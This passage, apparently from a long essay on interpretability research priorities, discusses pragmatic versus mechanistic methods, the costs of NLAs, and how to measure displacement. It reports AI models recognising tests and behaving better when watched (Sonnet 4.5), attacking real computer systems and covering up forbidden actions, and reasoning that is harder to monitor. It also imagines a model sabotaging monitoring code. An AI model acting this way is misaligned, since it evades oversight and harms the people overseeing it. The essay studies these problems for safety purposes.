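The team was also impressed by how well simple methods worked on newer models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. They then subtracted that difference from the model's activations, which made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that ambitious reverse engineering contributed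 nothing useful to this result, and that the experiment became possible only once models could recognize tests.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's announcement, is more moderate than its critics sometimes suggest. It concedes that ambitious goals might still be reached with more time and investment, and it doesn't call for work on them to stop. It argues that more researchers who share the team's goals should work on practical problems.

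### Anthropic's turn to safety work with earlier effects

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey said the team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Several of the reasons are urgent. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody had to find out why and explain it to the public, and the answer often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team had recently put a lot of effort into these investigations.

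Models are also becoming harder to monitor from their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of a model's thinking appears in text, a monitor that reads activations becomes more valuable.

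The long-term program had also had difficulty producing a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate activations into text were making progress. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

### Whether price played a part

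NLAs can't have prompted Google DeepMind's decision, because the team announced it five months before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their paper on NLAs. Nanda had doubts even before the announcement. According to a 2025 interview by Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. Nanda contrasts SAEs with two simpler methods, steering vectors and linear probes, neither of which produces a verbal explanation.

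Those simpler methods are cheap. Running Gemma 3 27B on two 100-token prompts to get a steering vector would cost about two thousandths of a cent, compared with $285 to train a wide transcoder for one layer. But the team judged the SAEs on performance, so they would have lost the comparison even if they had been free. Google also released its largest set of dictionaries, for the Gemma 3 models, in the same month as the announcement. Most of that work must have come before the decision, but the timing doesn't suggest that the team could no longer afford dictionaries.

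Verbal explanations had more influence at Anthropic, where progress in translating activations into text helped shape the new priorities. However, the reasons described above don't include saving resources. An NLA uses at least 130 times as much compute to explain a token as the model used to process it, though its explanations save the time of people who would otherwise interpret features or graphs.

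For both teams, price probably mattered most in staff time. At the assumed $300,000 a year per person, six months of work by 25 researchers costs $3.75 million, which Anthropic spends in about half an hour. The money is easy to find, but judging by the number of papers, perhaps only 100 to 300 people in the world can do this work. A researcher who is investigating a security incident is unavailable for a long-term project. The main cause of this crowding out is the greater need for safety work rather than the lower price of explanations.

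### Whether standards have fallen

Standards in interpretability were not especially high even before language models made verbal explanations easy to produce. Cammarata says the idea of superposition took hold partly because of one circuit in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah showed only that one such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example with the right structure. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit. Much of the field still spent years working from that explanation, which was written by people rather than a language model.

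The paper on NLAs compares well with this history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked every case study by another method, such as an intervention, an attribution graph or a search of the training data. They also dealt sensibly with whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly, by using conversations in which such suspicion should be more or less common. Such suspicion appeared in the NLA's explanations more often for test conversations than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

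This is good evidence about one group's published standards. But the case studies were chosen for publication, and the paper can't show how often other people accept an NLA's explanation without checking it. Most of the claims in the public Gemma NLA's explanations lack support in the text, so a user who does this will often be wrong.

### Detailed work that continued through 2026

Several substantial mechanistic studies appeared after May 2026, which suggests that verbal explanations weren't quickly replacing detailed analysis. In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a long study that relies on measurement and intervention. Seven of its 16 authors had also worked on the paper about NLAs, so learning to produce verbal explanations hadn't stopped them from doing other work.

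In November, Tigges and colleagues described three ways their view of neurons could fail. Single neurons might have no identifiable role, they might respond to things no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict their activations. The team tested each possibility and included comparisons with random directions.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, from the same month, shows how cheap explanations can be a starting point for such tests. They chose neurons based on automated descriptions and Jacobian lens readings, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, and then tested what the neurons could do. When they studied the unlearning of hazardous knowledge about topics such as hacking, most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only questioned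 the model might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

These studies are weaker evidence about the future. A paper that appears in November reflects decisions made months earlier, so a change in priorities during 2026 may not reduce the number of detailed studies until 2027. Two of the three studies also came from Anthropic, one of them from fellows whose projects may not follow the main team's priorities. The third came from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that networks are understandable.

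Commercial interest in mechanistic work was also growing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Talks are weaker evidence than a purchase, but they suggest that demand is not limited to cheap verbal explanations.

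Cammarata's 26,000-word essay prompted a widespread debate, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A month later, inneratom-ai posted a check of the companion paper, using 23 models. The LessWrong version initially had a score of 1 and no comments. A first post by an unknown group rarely attracts many readers, and both pieces are about neurons, so verbal explanations didn't cause the difference. But if checks attract so little attention, researchers have less reason to do them, whatever they cost. inneratom-ai still plans a labeling study to test Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

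### Arguments over long-term work

Some critics think the practical turn itself could displace rigorous work, even without easily produced verbal explanations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this argument most clearly. Interpretability methods need extra resources to access a model's internals, yet researchers compare their results with those of methods that use only inputs and outputs. The methods that win this comparison survive, but they may not be the ones that produced the most understanding. The post suggests that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result. By its account, NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation and the explanation may be invented.

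The comparison with simpler methods is fair when both aim at the same result, such as detecting dangerous requests. But a test of detection accuracy doesn't measure understanding that later helps with a problem nobody has thought of yet. NLAs are also better than the post suggests at one practical task. In an auditing game, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive more often than agents with other tools. The objection about invented explanations is harder to answer.

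*Balancing rigor and utility* objects that the framework has no procedure for noticing when a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal behind it. Google DeepMind recommends trying to break one's own proxies, but the paper asks when and how this should be done, and who should do it. The Sonnet 4.5 episode illustrates the danger. A misalignment rate of 0% looked like a success, and the researchers discovered the problem partly because the number was too good to believe. They might not have noticed a fall from 8% to 5% with the same cause.

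In a comment published with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter defends curiosity as a guide to research. The commenter argues that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A field that funds only work expected to be useful within ten years would miss such discoveries. The commenter also fears that a new generation of safety researchers will give up on understanding intelligence before learning what that would look like.

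Other commenters replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that a series of them could greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving the whole problem. One pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. The first commenter answered that deep learning had succeeded by postponing the search for understanding and pursuing measurable results instead. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small reductions in risk will be enough. If safety depends on a deep theory of how these systems think, even a well-chosen series of practical projects might not produce one.

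Nanda still wants to leave room for curiosity. The team lets researchers explore, for example by reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, but aims to check after two weeks whether they have found something they can test on an objective task. This protects a team from spending a year on an attractive idea that leads nowhere, but it may also end some projects too early. The neuron research took Cammarata many months, and it's hard to say what an objective task would have shown after two weeks.

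Practical work can also increase the demand for rigor. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming or just confused, and the two cases call for very different responses. A company that wants to warn others will need a rigorous account of what happened and why, and an unchecked paragraph from an NLA would persuade few people who had reason to doubt it.

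Cammarata offers a more optimistic defense of mechanistic work, arguing that if neurons are mostly understandable, researchers can study the network directly and have AI agents run large-scale experiments to test their explanations. The labor costs that made the ambitious program look hopeless might then fall along with the cost of explanations. But *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanisms. If Hilton is right, readable neurons are only a small start, since describing each part can leave the interactions between them unexplained.

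### Data that would show displacement

Staff time would be the most useful measure, but the available estimates are rough. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked in that area in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability, which is between 13% and 38% of the two groups combined. The categories overlap, since Lee Sharkey appears under both, and neither separates people who produce verbal explanations from people who test them.

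A later survey would have to report absolute numbers as well as shares. If practical interpretability grew from 45 people to 150 while reverse engineering stayed at 150, reverse engineering's share would fall from 77% to 50% without anyone leaving it. Displacement means that fewer people do rigorous analysis than otherwise would have. If the number of people doing rigorous analysis fell, and those who left were now producing explanations that nobody tests, that would be strong evidence of displacement.

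Compute shares are easier for a company to record, but they could be badly misleading. Suppose a team spends $54 to $208 running an NLA on a million tokens, then follows up with ten interventions that use a few cents of compute each and $3,000 of staff time in total. More than 99% of the compute then goes to producing explanations, even though more than 90% of the money goes to testing them. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, but for that to help here, they would need to publish staff hours too.

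**The proportion of verbal findings that somebody later tests** seems the most direct measure, but it makes more sense to count only findings that influenced a decision, such as whether to release or retrain a model. The proportion across all findings would fall even in the best case. If a team goes from 50 explanations and 50 tests to 30,000 explanations and 100 tests, it doubles its testing, but the proportion drops from 100% to 0.3%. An auditor could pick 100 findings that influenced decisions at random and look up whether anyone had tested them before the decision. At an assumed 15 minutes each, this would cost $3,750 and give the proportion to within about ten percentage points.

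Even good records wouldn't prove that cheap explanations caused a change, because security incidents and better models affect research at the same time. The release of NLAs for some open models but not others offers a partial way round this. Researchers could count the intervention studies on both groups of models for a year before and after May 2026, and calculate

effect = (change for models with an NLA) − (change for models without one)

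A negative number would suggest that NLAs displace tests, and a positive one would suggest that they increase demand for tests. Researchers who like to run interventions may choose a model because it has an NLA and other free tools, which would bias the comparison by making NLAs look better for rigorous work than they are.
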